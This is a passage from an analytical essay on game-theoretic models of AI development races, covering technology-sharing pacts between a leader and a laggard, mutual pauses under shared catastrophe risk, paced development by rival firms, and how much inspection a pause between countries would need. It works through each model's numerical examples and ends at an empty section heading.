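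With these numbers, a discovery that only the leader has is worth 17.1 to it today, because it brings in 0.9 every period starting with the next one. Sharing the discovery lowers the leader's payoff by 8.55 and raises the laggard's by the same amount, so the transfer itself creates no joint gain. The gain from a pact comes from the laggard stopping its research, which saves the laggard its research costs and spares both players the accidents that research could cause. Economists had already identified the saving in research costs in patent races. Gallini and Winter (1985), in *Licensing in the Theory of Innovation*, count the elimination of wasteful research spending as one of the two main gains from licensing.

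Without a pact, one of two kinds of race usually follows. In a perpetual race, both players do research until one of them finds the decisive technology. In a limited race, a player that falls far enough behind drops out for good. If research is unprofitable enough, neither player ever starts.

### The terms of the pact

Under the pact, the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one. Suppose the leader has made twelve discoveries and the laggard has ten. When the leader makes its thirteenth, it gives the laggard the eleventh, and the gap is two again. The only exception is the last discovery, the decisive technology, after which the leader hands over nothing.

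A grim trigger enforces these terms. If the laggard does any research, or if the leader makes a discovery and shares nothing, the two sides race permanently.

Under the pact, the leader is certain to win. It reaches the decisive technology no later than it would in a race where it stayed ahead, which takes 25 periods on average in the main example. Development is safer, though, because only one player is causing accidents.

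The two sides are tempted to break the pact at different times. The laggard can break it at the start of any period by doing research. The leader is tempted just after a discovery, when withholding the older one would start the race with a lead one step longer than before. If the gap is two, for instance, the leader compares the pact with a race in which the laggard is three steps behind.

### When a wide gap prevents a race

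A laggard with little chance of winning may be easy to satisfy, which Stafford and Trager call the hopeless laggard effect. They prove that the effect holds only if the benefit of each discovery is below a certain threshold. Below that threshold, a large enough gap always makes it possible to keep the laggard from racing. This can happen in two ways.

The laggard may drop out unprompted. Even one that can't win gains something by rediscovering what the leader already knows, since it then gets half the benefit of each discovery. It keeps going if this is worth more than the research costs it, including the damage from its own accidents:

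v × (benefit / 2) × δ / (1 − δ) > 1 + accident damage

In the main example, the left side is 3.8 times the benefit and the right side is 1.25. A distant laggard therefore quits if a discovery brings a benefit of less than about 0.33 per period, even if the leader offers it nothing.

If the benefit is higher, the laggard will race at any distance, but the leader may still pay to prevent its accidents. By withholding one discovery the leader stays one step further ahead, which is worth half the benefit in each period until the race ends. In exchange it has to live with the laggard's accidents. When the laggard is too far behind to threaten the leader's victory, nothing else is at stake for the leader, so it keeps sharing if:

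accident damage ≥ benefit / 2

In the example, this condition holds if the benefit is at most 0.5. A wide gap can therefore prevent a race when the benefit is below 0.33, because the laggard gives up, and when it is between 0.33 and 0.5, because the leader shares. The second range would disappear if accidents caused less than about 0.15 in damage per period. The risk of accidents therefore makes the leader more willing to share, provided that the damage crosses borders and the leader knows it does.

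### When only a middle gap works

The main example sets the benefit at 0.9, well above both thresholds. When the laggard is far behind, it keeps racing, and the leader won't share its technology to stop it. Any deal then depends on the leader's fear of losing, which is greatest when the gap is small. But if the gap is too small, the laggard would rather keep racing than make a deal. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

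The table shows how much each player gains by keeping the pact instead of breaking it and racing. The amounts follow from the rules above and are in today's terms, like the 17.1 for an exclusive discovery. A player with a negative figure breaks the pact. The last two columns repeat the calculation with the loser's loss cut from 4 to 1.

| Gap | Laggard, loss of 4 | Leader, loss of 4 | Laggard, loss of 1 | Leader, loss of 1 |
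|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.1 | +3.1 | +2.5 | −1.2 |
| 2 | +2.2 | +0.8 | +5.9 | −1.6 |
| 3 | +5.8 | −0.5 | +7.8 | −1.8 |
| 4 | +7.8 | −1.2 | +8.9 | −2.0 |

With a loss of 4, the pact works only at a gap of two. The laggard breaks it at a gap of one, and the leader breaks it at a gap of three or more.

When the gap is two, the leader loses 8.55 by handing over the older discovery. Sharing keeps the pact going, which is worth 37.2 to the leader from the next period on, whereas a race against a laggard three behind would be worth 27.3. That difference of 9.8 is worth about 9.35 today, slightly more than the loss from sharing. If the laggard is four behind when the race starts, the race is worth 28.7 to the leader, and the advantage of continuing the pact is too small to make up for the 8.55 loss.

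The pact is worth −2.4 to the laggard at every gap, because the laggard will eventually lose the race and be worse off for it. The laggard accepts because racing from two behind, with a 24 percent chance of winning, is worth −4.7. It would do better still if both players stopped research altogether and kept what they have now, but the leader would then give up the whole 37.2.

Four conditions are together enough to produce the Goldilocks effect:

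- Discoveries come quickly enough.
- The benefit of each discovery is in a middle range, above the level at which a wide gap alone could prevent a race.
- Any single discovery is unlikely enough to be the decisive technology.
- The stakes, meaning the prize plus the loss, are high enough.

The first and third conditions make the knowledge sharing long-lasting and valuable, so both sides have a lot to lose by ending it. The second has an upper limit because a higher benefit increases both sides' temptation to cheat. With everything else in the example unchanged, the pact works at every gap of two or more if the benefit is 0.4, at gaps of two to five if it is 0.6, at gaps of two or three if it is 0.8, and at no gap if it is 1.1.

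### Why higher stakes can help

The pact requires the stakes to be high enough. This is the most surprising of the four conditions, because one would expect a bigger prize or a worse defeat to make rivals less willing to cooperate. When the loss is only 1, the laggard is happy to let the leader win, even from one step behind, but the leader refuses the pact. Losing the race wouldn't hurt the leader much, so it won't give up half the value of a discovery to avoid losing.

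Raising the loss makes both players more anxious about the outcome of a race, so the leader becomes willing to share at wider gaps and the laggard becomes unwilling to give up at small ones. The laggard will always accept at some gap, because its chance of winning shrinks towards zero as the gap widens, while the value of the shared knowledge stays the same. If the stakes are high enough, the leader is still willing to share at that gap.

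The next table varies the loss and keeps the other numbers in the main example.

| Loser's loss per period | Gaps at which both keep the pact |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | 1 |
| 2.5 | None |
| 4 | 2 |
| 5.5 | 2, 3 |
| 8 | 3 |
| 10 | 3, 4 |

Higher stakes widen the range of gaps at which the pact works and shift that range towards larger gaps. For two rivals with a fixed gap, the stakes can therefore be too high as well as too low. At a gap of two, the leader refuses to share if the loss from coming second is below 3.0, and the laggard refuses to stop if it is above 5.8. A government that convinced its rival that second place would be ruinous might therefore destroy a working pact.

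The row at 2.5 is empty only because the model counts knowledge in whole discoveries. If the players' payoffs are extended smoothly between the whole numbers, both keep the pact at gaps from about 1.1 to 1.6, a range that contains no whole number. Stafford and Trager suspect that if knowledge were continuous, there might always be some range of very small gaps at which the laggard would refuse, even in the cases where cooperation works at a gap of one. The model is therefore better evidence that a middle range exists than of exactly where it starts and ends.

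### Why shared knowledge can succeed where payments fail

The leader could instead pay the laggard to stay out. A single upfront payment fails if nobody can enforce the contract, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Regular payments avoid that problem, but the most the leader will pay falls as the gap grows and the laggard's threat weakens.

This can prevent a deal from the start. Suppose the laggard would still race at a gap of three but would drop out at four. Once the gap reaches four, the leader stops paying. A laggard that is three behind knows that the leader's next discovery will end the payments, so if it expects that discovery soon, it will race while it still can. The leader foresees this and has no reason to pay at a gap of three either. Two is then the last gap at which the leader would pay, and the same reasoning applies at each smaller gap until no deal is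 left.

Whether the laggard will accept payments therefore depends largely on how soon the leader makes its next discovery. If the leader makes one in 80 percent of periods, the laggard can expect little more than one further payment. If it makes one in 5 percent of periods, the payments will last another 20 periods on average, which may be enough to satisfy the laggard. Stafford and Trager find that sharing knowledge works better than payments when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the decisive technology is probably far off. Quick discoveries don't harm the sharing pact, because sharing keeps the gap from growing.

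The political scientist William Spaniel found the same weakness in concessions to countries that might build nuclear weapons. *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (Spaniel 2016) argues that a country which expects to lose the ability to build them can't rely on its rival's promise, because the rival will stop making concessions once that ability is gone. Concessions can work if the country keeps the ability, and a later model in *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel 2019) finds that they hold because cutting them off would make the recipient start building.

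According to Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements*, the recipient in Spaniel's model keeps to the deal partly because it expects a better outcome in every period than if it took the concessions and built weapons anyway. The laggard in a sharing pact has the same reason to comply, since it receives a new discovery every few periods for as long as it stays out of the race.

Payments have advantages over sharing. Stafford and Trager find that only payments work in some cases, while either arrangement would work in others. A deal based on payments is also less vulnerable to surprises, because the growing gap makes a return to racing steadily less attractive to the laggard. Under a sharing pact, the laggard stays just as close behind until the end and could return to racing just as easily. But in some cases payments only postpone the race, because the leader eventually stops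 paying a laggard that is still willing to race, and a perpetual race begins.

A leader could also offer something between money and knowledge. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis distinguish between sharing resources, sharing access to AI systems and sharing profits. Stafford and Trager also mention access, such as letting the laggard use a system over the internet without learning how it works. This would be safer for the leader, but by the logic of their model it has the same flaw as cash, because a country that only uses the leader's systems still falls further behind in knowledge. Computing power is different because the laggard could use it for its own research if the deal broke down.

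Combining knowledge and money could work better than using either alone. At a gap of three in the main example, the leader gives up the pact to gain 0.5, while the laggard would gain 5.8 from it. If the laggard paid a fee of about 0.1 for each discovery, the leader would keep sharing. A fee of 0.45 would be enough at any wider gap, and each discovery is worth 8.55 to the laggard. The upper limit on the gap therefore depends on the assumption that the laggard can't pay for what it receives. The lower limit is harder to remove. At a gap of one, the laggard needs an extra 4.1 to stay out, but the leader can't credibly promise more than about 3.3, because a larger promise would tempt it to break the pact after its next discovery.

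### When one side can cheat unseen

So far, both players have seen everything the other does. Stafford and Trager drop this assumption in two extensions, one for each player.

In the first, the laggard can do research in secret. This gives it a chance of overtaking the leader. If its research goes badly, it still receives the leader's older discoveries, so it never falls further behind than it was when the pact began. But it can't make much use of what it learns without revealing the research. An accident also reveals the research, and the pact then ends.

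Some pacts that work under full observation fail when the leader can't monitor the laggard, because the leader expects the laggard to cheat and refuses to share. Others survive because secret research isn't worthwhile for the laggard if the decisive technology is probably a long way off or if accidents are frequent or severe. For some parameter values, the laggard would stay honest even if it could never be caught, since it gets the ordinary discoveries without doing research and a small chance of winning wouldn't justify doing the research itself.

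Secrecy also makes the frequency of accidents matter, even when the average damage is the same. Frequent small accidents are equivalent to rare large ones under full observation, but when research is hidden, frequent accidents are better for the pact because they expose cheating sooner.

In the second extension, the laggard can't see whether the leader has made a discovery, so it can't demand an old discovery each time the leader makes a new one. Instead, the leader hands over one discovery at fixed intervals, say every four periods, and the pact ends if the leader misses a date or the laggard does research.

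The gap then grows or shrinks with the leader's luck. If the leader has a 25 percent chance of a discovery in each period, it makes one discovery between transfers on average, but in 32 percent of these intervals it makes none. If it starts two discoveries ahead and makes none in the first three intervals, which happens about 3 percent of the time, it will have nothing left to hand over. The laggard can't distinguish this bad luck from a broken promise, so it has to end the pact. A run of good luck can also threaten the pact by putting the leader so far ahead that it no longer wants to share.

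Every such pact therefore has some chance of collapsing even if neither side is at fault. Stafford and Trager's computations suggest that the pact can still be an equilibrium if the chance of a discovery and its benefit are both in a middle range, and any one discovery is unlikely enough to be decisive.

They also argue that limited cheating may matter less than it seems. A leader can conceal a discovery only by not selling products based on it, and the laggard has already conceded the race for the decisive technology. If the laggard can do a little secret research, it may join a pact it would otherwise refuse. But a large secret programme would need staff and equipment that are hard to hide. This last point rests on plausibility, and the two extensions don't test it. Each extension also examines only one kind of secrecy, so neither shows what happens when both players can hide something.

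Even if neither side cheats, counting discoveries is difficult in practice. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could release all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule. A rule based on dates would fix the gap in months. If research sped up, the leader would make more discoveries in those months, and the gap in discoveries could grow beyond the range in which the leader wants to share.

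### Which assumptions the pact depends on

The hopeless laggard result has a mathematical proof. The conditions for the Goldilocks effect come partly from that proof and partly from numerical computation, so they may not cover every case. The public text is still a preliminary draft from July 2022. GovAI, the research organisation where Stafford was working, lists no later version on its *International institutions and agreements* publications list, and CERIS's list of Trager's publications names no journal for the paper.

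Both players also have to believe that the pact can never be restored once broken, which is hard to believe. Suppose the leader is two steps ahead and withholds a discovery, and the race begins with the laggard three steps behind. If the laggard later makes up one step, the gap is two again, and both would gain by returning to the pact. But a leader that expected to return to it would do better by cheating. In the main example, withholding would be worth 32.5 to the leader and sharing only 26.8. Both sides would want to drop the threat of ending the pact permanently at the first opportunity, so the threat may not deter either of them.

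Whenever keeping the pact is an equilibrium, racing is one too, so rivals who could keep a pact may never start one. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds the same in a model of firms that could agree to develop AI at a safe pace. Fear of setting off a race can hold the firms to that pace, but all of them racing is also an equilibrium, however long a breach takes to notice.

In the main example, the pact wouldn't work at any gap if research accidents did no damage. The model assumes that both players agree on how large this damage is, but critics of an international agency for AI doubt that states do. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists this among the main criticisms of the comparison with nuclear power, and replies that the key states agree to a remarkable extent that frontier AI could threaten national security. That reply doesn't fully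 answer the criticism here, because the pact requires the leader to fear damage to itself from accidents in its rival's laboratories, and a state can see AI as a security threat for other reasons.

The same paper mentions the objection that AI is intangible software, unlike nuclear material. This matters for a sharing pact because the leader may not control what the laggard learns. In the model, knowledge moves only when the leader chooses to share it, but in Gan's main case four-fifths of the laggard's progress comes from the leader without any agreement. Such a laggard has less to gain from a pact and loses less if the leader stops sharing. The leader also gives up less by sharing, since the laggard would soon have had the knowledge anyway. Which effect is stronger would depend on how quickly knowledge leaks and whether it still leaks to a laggard that has shut down its own research.

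Effort is all or nothing in the model, and both players are equally good at research. A real laggard could keep a small programme going, as countries without nuclear weapons do when they run civilian reactors. Stafford and Trager accept that a practical agreement might permit related research that didn't come too close to the forbidden technology. The assumption of equal ability may matter more. Erkal and Minehart find in their model of licensing between firms that differences in ability can reverse the usual pattern, in which firms share less as they approach the market. A laggard that was better at research than the leader would be a threat from further behind. The leader would then have a reason to share for longer, but the laggard would be more reluctant to stop.

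The model also leaves out sabotage and war. If the laggard could damage the leader's research, it would have a threat that didn't depend on its own knowledge, and the leader might keep sharing at gaps where it would otherwise stop. For the same reason, a deal based on payments could work where it would otherwise fail. But if the leader could also use sabotage, and could easily disable a distant laggard's programme, it would have less reason to share anything.

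The model also has no third competitor. If there were one, a pact with a single laggard would be worth less to the leader, because the leader could still lose to the other rival. Knowledge shared with one rival might also reach the other. The leader might have to make a pact with both at once, even if only one was at a suitable distance behind it.

The model doesn't include people outside the pact, and Stafford and Trager point out that a deal that suits both players may be bad for everyone else. If the technology is very dangerous, the rest of the world might prefer a complete ban to a pact under which the leader keeps developing it. If the technology is very beneficial, any agreement that delays it might leave the world worse off.

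## Mutual pauses when the technology could harm both sides

In a mutual pause, both sides stop, whereas the technology-sharing pact stops only the laggard. The leader also doesn't have to give the laggard anything. The usual argument for a pause is that hurrying could cause a disaster that hurts both sides. Whether this danger is enough to keep them in the deal depends on what each could gain by racing while the other waits, which changes with the gap between them.

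### Why close rivals cut safety most

The argument goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In its model, each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first advanced AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.4, the AI has a 40 percent chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the enmity between them.

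Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the gap is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake only by going below s − 0.2. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5s to the laggard, while overtaking is worth at most s − 0.2. The two are equal at s = 0.4, so a leader any safer than that would tempt the laggard to undercut it. In general:

leader's safety = gap / enmity, up to a maximum of 1

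When enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is zero if the gap between the teams is 0.5 or more, 60 percent if it is 0.2, and 80 percent if it is 0.1. If the teams are exactly level, both abandon safety and disaster is certain.

That last result is so extreme partly because the smallest advantage in score decides the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose model includes luck, find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. The payoffs in Armstrong and colleagues' model also matter, because at the highest enmity a disaster is no worse for a team than losing, with both worth 0.

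Knowing the gap can also add to the danger. Suppose enmity is 1 and each of two teams is equally likely to have any capability from 0 to 2. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas then give a 42 percent chance of disaster if both teams know both capabilities, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and zero if neither knows either one. With five teams that all know one another's capabilities as well as their own, the chance rises to 67 percent.

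### How bad a disaster must be to hold a pause

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a disaster can be worse than losing. Two states each choose once whether to race or pause. A state that pauses continues under full precautions or resumes later, so one side still wins in the end and the leader keeps its better odds. The winner causes a disaster 15 percent of the time if it raced and never if it paused. A state that races while its rival pauses gains the equivalent of an extra 0.15 of capability.

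If the winner takes everything, a state gets 1 for a safe win and 0 for a safe loss, and both states get −C in a disaster. The harm C is therefore a multiple of the prize. With noise of 0.1 in the logistic curve, racing alone multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^1.5, or about 4.5.

Two equal states have even odds if both pause. If one races alone, its odds become 4.5 to 1, a chance of 82 percent. It also creates a 12.3 percent chance of disaster, which is 15 percent of 82. Each disaster costs the racing state the prize it would have won plus C, so it will keep the pause if:

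0.123 × (1 + C) ≥ 0.82 − 0.50

This holds once C is about 1.6. The same calculation at a gap of 0.2 gives very different results for the two sides:

| State that considers racing alone | Chance of winning if both pause | Chance of winning if it races alone | Disaster risk it creates | Disaster cost that deters it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either, at parity | 50% | 82% | 12.3% | 1.59 |
| Leader, gap of 0.2 | 88% | 97% | 14.6% | Any |
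| Laggard, gap of 0.2 | 12% | 38% | 5.7% | 3.56 |

Racing raises the leader's chance of winning by only nine percentage points, and nearly 15 percent of the time it would ruin a victory the leader was already likely to have. So the leader keeps the pause even if a disaster is no worse than losing. The laggard triples its chance of winning by racing and creates less than half as much risk as the leader would, because it causes a disaster only if it wins.

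At a cost of 3.56, a state that is certain to lose would refuse a gamble between outright victory and disaster if the chance of disaster were more than 22 percent. At 1.59, it would accept a chance of up to 39 percent. A laggard must therefore fear disaster considerably more than an equal rival must before it will keep the same pause.

A state may also pause although its rival is racing. This takes a higher cost, because the state gives up more of its chance of winning. If s is the safety level of a racing state (0.85), W the winner's advantage, B the racing boost divided by the noise (1.5), and q the state's chance of losing when both follow the same policy, the two conditions are:

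pause if the rival pauses: C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1

pause even if the rival races: C ≥ [sW / (1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × q − 1

With these numbers they reduce to 5.18q − 1 and 19.73q − 1. Applying each to the leader and to the laggard gives the model's four thresholds:

| Gap | Leader keeps a mutual pause | Laggard keeps a mutual pause | Leader pauses even if the laggard races | Laggard pauses even if the leader races |
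|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.59 | 1.59 | 8.86 | 8.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 2.79 | 4.31 | 13.4 |
| 0.2 | Any cost | 3.56 | 1.35 | 16.4 |
| 0.4 | Any cost | 4.09 | Any cost | 18.4 |

At parity, both states race if the disaster cost is below 1.59. Between 1.59 and 8.86, mutual racing and a mutual pause are both equilibria, so each state will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. Above 8.86, both pause.

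At a gap of 0.2, both states still race if the cost is below 1.35. Between 1.35 and 3.56, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard takes advantage by racing. Roussel and colleagues call this subversion. Above 3.56, both pause without needing to trust each other, because the leader would pause anyway and the laggard's best response is to pause too.

A gap therefore makes a mutual pause harder to get but, if a disaster would be costly enough, more reliable. If a disaster costs five times the prize, two equal states could still race out of mistrust, but a leader and a laggard with a gap of 0.2 between them could not. The laggard's cost threshold for pausing approaches 4.18 times the prize as the gap grows, so if both sides believe the cost is higher than that, a mutual pause is an equilibrium at any gap.

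The thresholds are sensitive to the other numbers. If the loser gets 30 percent of the winner's payoff instead of nothing, the cost needed at a gap of 0.2 falls from 3.56 to 2.19. If the noise doubles to 0.2, it falls to 1.57, because skipping precautions then has less effect on who wins.

The 15 percent risk is Roussel and colleagues' estimate, based on surveys of AI researchers. Between 38 and 51 percent of those researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more. The model also uses 0.15 for the capability a state gains by skipping precautions, which the surveys don't cover. If racing gave a third of that gain and carried the same risk, the laggard would keep the pause at a cost of 1.31.

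### Why the gap affects a pause and a pact in opposite ways

In Stafford and Trager's main example, the laggard breaks the technology-sharing pact when the gap is small, and the leader breaks it when the gap is large. In the pause model, by contrast, a larger gap makes the leader more willing to keep the pause and the laggard less willing. With a disaster cost of 3, keeping the pause instead of racing alone is worth 0.17 of the prize to each state at parity. At a gap of 0.3, it is worth 0.56 to the leader and −0.03 to the laggard.

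This is because a pause leaves the laggard with the same poor odds and gives it nothing in return, whereas the pact gives it discoveries in exchange for a chance of winning that shrinks as the gap grows. The leader keeps its lead in a pause without handing anything over, but under the pact it has to share discoveries to guarantee its victory, and that guarantee is worth less to it when the laggard is far behind.

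If the leader could pay the laggard to pause, the laggard's objection would be easy to overcome. At a gap of 0.2 and a disaster cost of 2, the laggard gains 0.09 of the prize by racing while the leader pauses, and the leader loses 0.37. Any payment between those amounts would leave both better off, provided it gave the laggard a reason to keep pausing, such as instalments that stop if the laggard races.

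The laggard might also keep the pause if it expected the leader to respond to a breach by immediately racing again. The laggard would then be back to a 12 percent chance of winning, now with a 15 percent risk of disaster, and would have done better to wait. But this threat is credible only if the disaster cost is below 1.35. Above that, the leader would rather keep pausing even after a breach, so a leader that fears disaster more than the laggard does has less power to deter the laggard from racing.

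The laggard's temptation to break the pause also depends on what causes disasters. In the pause model only the winner can cause one, so a distant laggard that races adds almost no danger. If racing instead carried a 15 percent chance of disaster whether or not the racing state won, perhaps because of research accidents, a wider gap would make the pause easier to keep. The laggard would keep it if the harm from a disaster were at least 1.34 at a gap of 0.2, but only 0.31 at a gap of 0.4.

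This helps explain why, in *Safety Not Guaranteed* by Stafford and colleagues, a weak laggard holds back until it has caught up. In that model, an early attempt can cause a disaster without bringing victory, and the laggard can wait and learn, whereas the states in Roussel and colleagues' model choose only once.

A leader's willingness to pause also depends on how long the pause would last. The leader that Roussel and colleagues describe is willing to pause because it still expects to win later. If it had to stop permanently, it would give up the win it expects.

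### A leader that waits for the laggard

In a third kind of restraint, described in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, the leader slows down until the follower catches up, and from then on the two advance together no faster than is safe.

The model has two firms, which can each develop at any speed from 0 to 1. Safety research moves a safety threshold forward at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits for good becomes possible, and the hazard, meaning the rate at which disaster strikes, rises or stays the same as the firm moves further ahead. Each firm's profit at any moment is:

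profit = e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

A firm's profit rises with its own progress at rate α and falls with its rival's progress at a smaller rate, β. Profits flow continuously, and neither firm ever wins outright. A firm that falls behind earns less but stays in business and can catch up.

The result depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety threshold exactly as valuable as it is with the actual, changing hazard. There are two cutoffs:

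lower cutoff = (1 − g)(α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − g)α

Fudenberg and Koh call it pacing when both firms keep to the safety threshold. If both race instead, each moves faster by 1 − g and its profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β), which is the lower cutoff. When the hazard is below this cutoff, racing together is better for the firms than pacing together, and firms that start level on the threshold cannot sustain pacing.

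The upper cutoff applies to a firm whose rival races whatever happens. If the firm slows to the safe speed, it gives up (1 − g)α of its own growth, and its rival's progress hurts it as much as before. When the hazard is above the upper cutoff, slowing down is worthwhile for a time even though the rival keeps racing, so permanent racing cannot be an equilibrium. Between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria.

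In one example, α is 2, β is 1, the discount rate is 3 and safety advances at half the maximum speed. The cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. The leader is exactly on the safety threshold and the follower is 0.1 behind. Payoffs are multiples of the leader's initial rate of profit.

If the leader races immediately, it gets 0.3448. If it keeps to the safe speed until the follower draws level, and the follower then races on, the leader has to race too and gets only 0.3396, because it has lost its lead in exchange for a short period without risk. If the follower also slows down once it is level, the formulas give the leader 0.370. The leader therefore does better by slowing down only if the follower will do the same after catching up, but both kinds of follower behave identically until then.

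A wider gap makes the leader less willing to wait. In the same example, waiting for a follower that will cooperate is worth 0.353 at a gap of 0.2. At a gap of 0.3 it is worth 0.344, slightly less than racing forever. Waiting and racing are worth the same at a gap of about 0.29, where the leader earns 2.4 times as much as the follower. If the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff, a leader on the safety threshold will wait for a follower no matter how far behind it is.

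The gap has the same effect here as in the technology-sharing pact, for a similar reason. Waiting compensates the laggard by letting it catch up, and the leader gives up more by waiting when its lead is larger. In Roussel and colleagues' pause, the laggard gets nothing, so it is the one that objects.

Even when the hazard is high enough to sustain pacing, the leader prefers to keep racing if capability is already far above the safety threshold, because stopping would mean a long period of danger and lost growth before safety catches up. Faster safety research, a greater hazard and more patience all make pacing easier to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but a state that expected the first finisher to dominate the other would have much more to lose by letting its rival catch up.

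### When states misjudge the danger or discount it

All these results assume that the players know how likely a disaster is and give it full weight, but governments may do neither. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

In the pause model, a modest error about risk can be enough to end a pause. If the laggard at a gap of 0.2 believes that racing carries a 5 percent risk of disaster when the true figure is 15 percent, it will keep the pause only if the harm from a disaster is at least 12.7 times the value of the prize, instead of 3.56 times. Better judgement by the leader can't make up for this. If the leader puts the harm at 5 times the prize and the laggard puts it at 2, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

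Roussel and colleagues agree that states act on the danger they perceive, but reply that the perceived danger is growing. They cite open letters from researchers and company heads, a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said AI poses risks to humanity, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. They also point to the safety institutes that governments have founded since.

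The trend is real, but it doesn't show that any government is near the thresholds. None of this evidence measures how a state would weigh a disaster against losing the race. The cited polls are also mostly American, but in the model the laggard's view is decisive. Governments can also take the danger seriously without slowing down. Six American AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), the accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on the speed of development.

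Self-interest can be enough to motivate restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms that care only about their own lost profits can keep development slow if the hazard is high enough. Any concern for the wider harm would make this restraint easier to sustain.

Gan's paper on AI companies suggests that competition for a commercial prize is often a bigger problem than indifference to others' losses. In its illustrative model, three equal companies racing each other take 18 months to build AI that surpasses human experts, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule they would take 69 months, and the chance would be 4 percent. The companies race both because each counts only its own share of the danger it creates and because each wants to win the prize. Removing the competition for the prize first would close over 90 percent of the gap between the two catastrophe probabilities.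 That figure drops to 65 percent when Gan averages over the order in which the two motives are removed, and to 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is also only 25 percent. One company slowing down alone would achieve much less than the common rule, because its rivals would slow down only part of the way.

A state might still worry that its rival will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that would each stop if the other did, but each suspects that the other never will and takes time to notice when it does. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria. If trust is high, even if it falls short of certainty, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

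Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, raises the more radical objection that the risk of disaster may fail to deter even players who judge it correctly. Tan's players decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence, and the first to deploy takes almost everything. If it goes wrong, both suffer equally. When a player compares deploying first with letting its rival do so, the harm from a disaster is the same in both cases and cancels out. A worse disaster therefore doesn't delay deployment and only widens what Tan calls the suicide region, the range of conditions in which players deploy even though the expected result is negative.

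The cancellation depends on the assumption that a player who holds back doesn't make a disaster any less likely. In the pause model, this is nearly true for the laggard when the gap is 0.2. If the laggard pauses while the leader races, the risk falls only from 15 percent to 14.6 percent, so the harm from a disaster would have to be 16.4 times the value of the prize to make the laggard pause. If the leader pauses while the laggard races, the risk falls to 5.7 percent, so harm of 1.35 times the prize is enough to make the leader pause.

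A RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon finds that players can cooperate before a race begins when the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan accepts that players may cooperate at that stage, but Tan's own result applies to a race already under way, in which each player assumes its rival will continue. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether a player can still change what its rival does. If it can't, Tan argues, the remaining remedies are to make the player that deploys an unsafe system liable for the harm or to require the winner to share the prize.

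## Hidden progress, verification and uncertainty about the gap

A threat to resume racing protects a mutual pause only if each side finds out in time that the other has cheated. Even rivals that know the exact gap between them must guard against a breakout, in which one side secretly advances during the pause. When rivals don't know the gap, learning it can make the race either safer or more dangerous.

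### How much monitoring a pause needs

In Gan's agreement game, two countries consider a pause that inspectors would monitor. As before, each country gets 2.5 from a mutual pause and 1.0 from a race. If one breaks out and the other doesn't respond, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6.

In these payoffs, surviving is worth 1 and controlling the technology is worth 4, and the countries split the 4 equally unless one breaks out alone. The risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. For example, cooperation is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country.

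If inspectors discover a breakout in time, the other country restarts its programme and both get the racing payoff of 1.0. The threat to restart is credible because waiting would give that country a payoff of only 0.6. When the laggard breaks out, "in time" means before it catches up with the halted leader, so the response window is the laggard's catch-up time minus any delay in restarting.

The monitoring rate is the average number of findings per month that inspectors would make while a country was cheating. If findings come at random, the chance that none comes within the window is e^(−rate × window). A country complies if cheating is worth no more than cooperating:

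1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−rate × window) ≤ 2.5

rate × window ≥ ln(2.2 / 1.5) = 0.383

A shorter window therefore requires a higher rate. But monitoring costs each country 27 times the rate, and cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither will pay for a rate above 1.5/27 = 0.0556, or about one finding every 18 months. Both conditions can hold only if:

window ≥ 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months

In the main example, the window is 12 months when the pause begins. Deterrence requires 0.032 findings per month, which reduces each country's payoff by 0.86 to 1.64, well above what it would get by racing.

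This is a weak form of security. Inspectors would catch a cheater in time in only 32 percent of cases, which is just enough to make cheating not worthwhile. A government that wanted to limit the chance of a successful breakout to 10 percent would need six times as much monitoring. That would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

### Why the window shrinks while the gap stays the same

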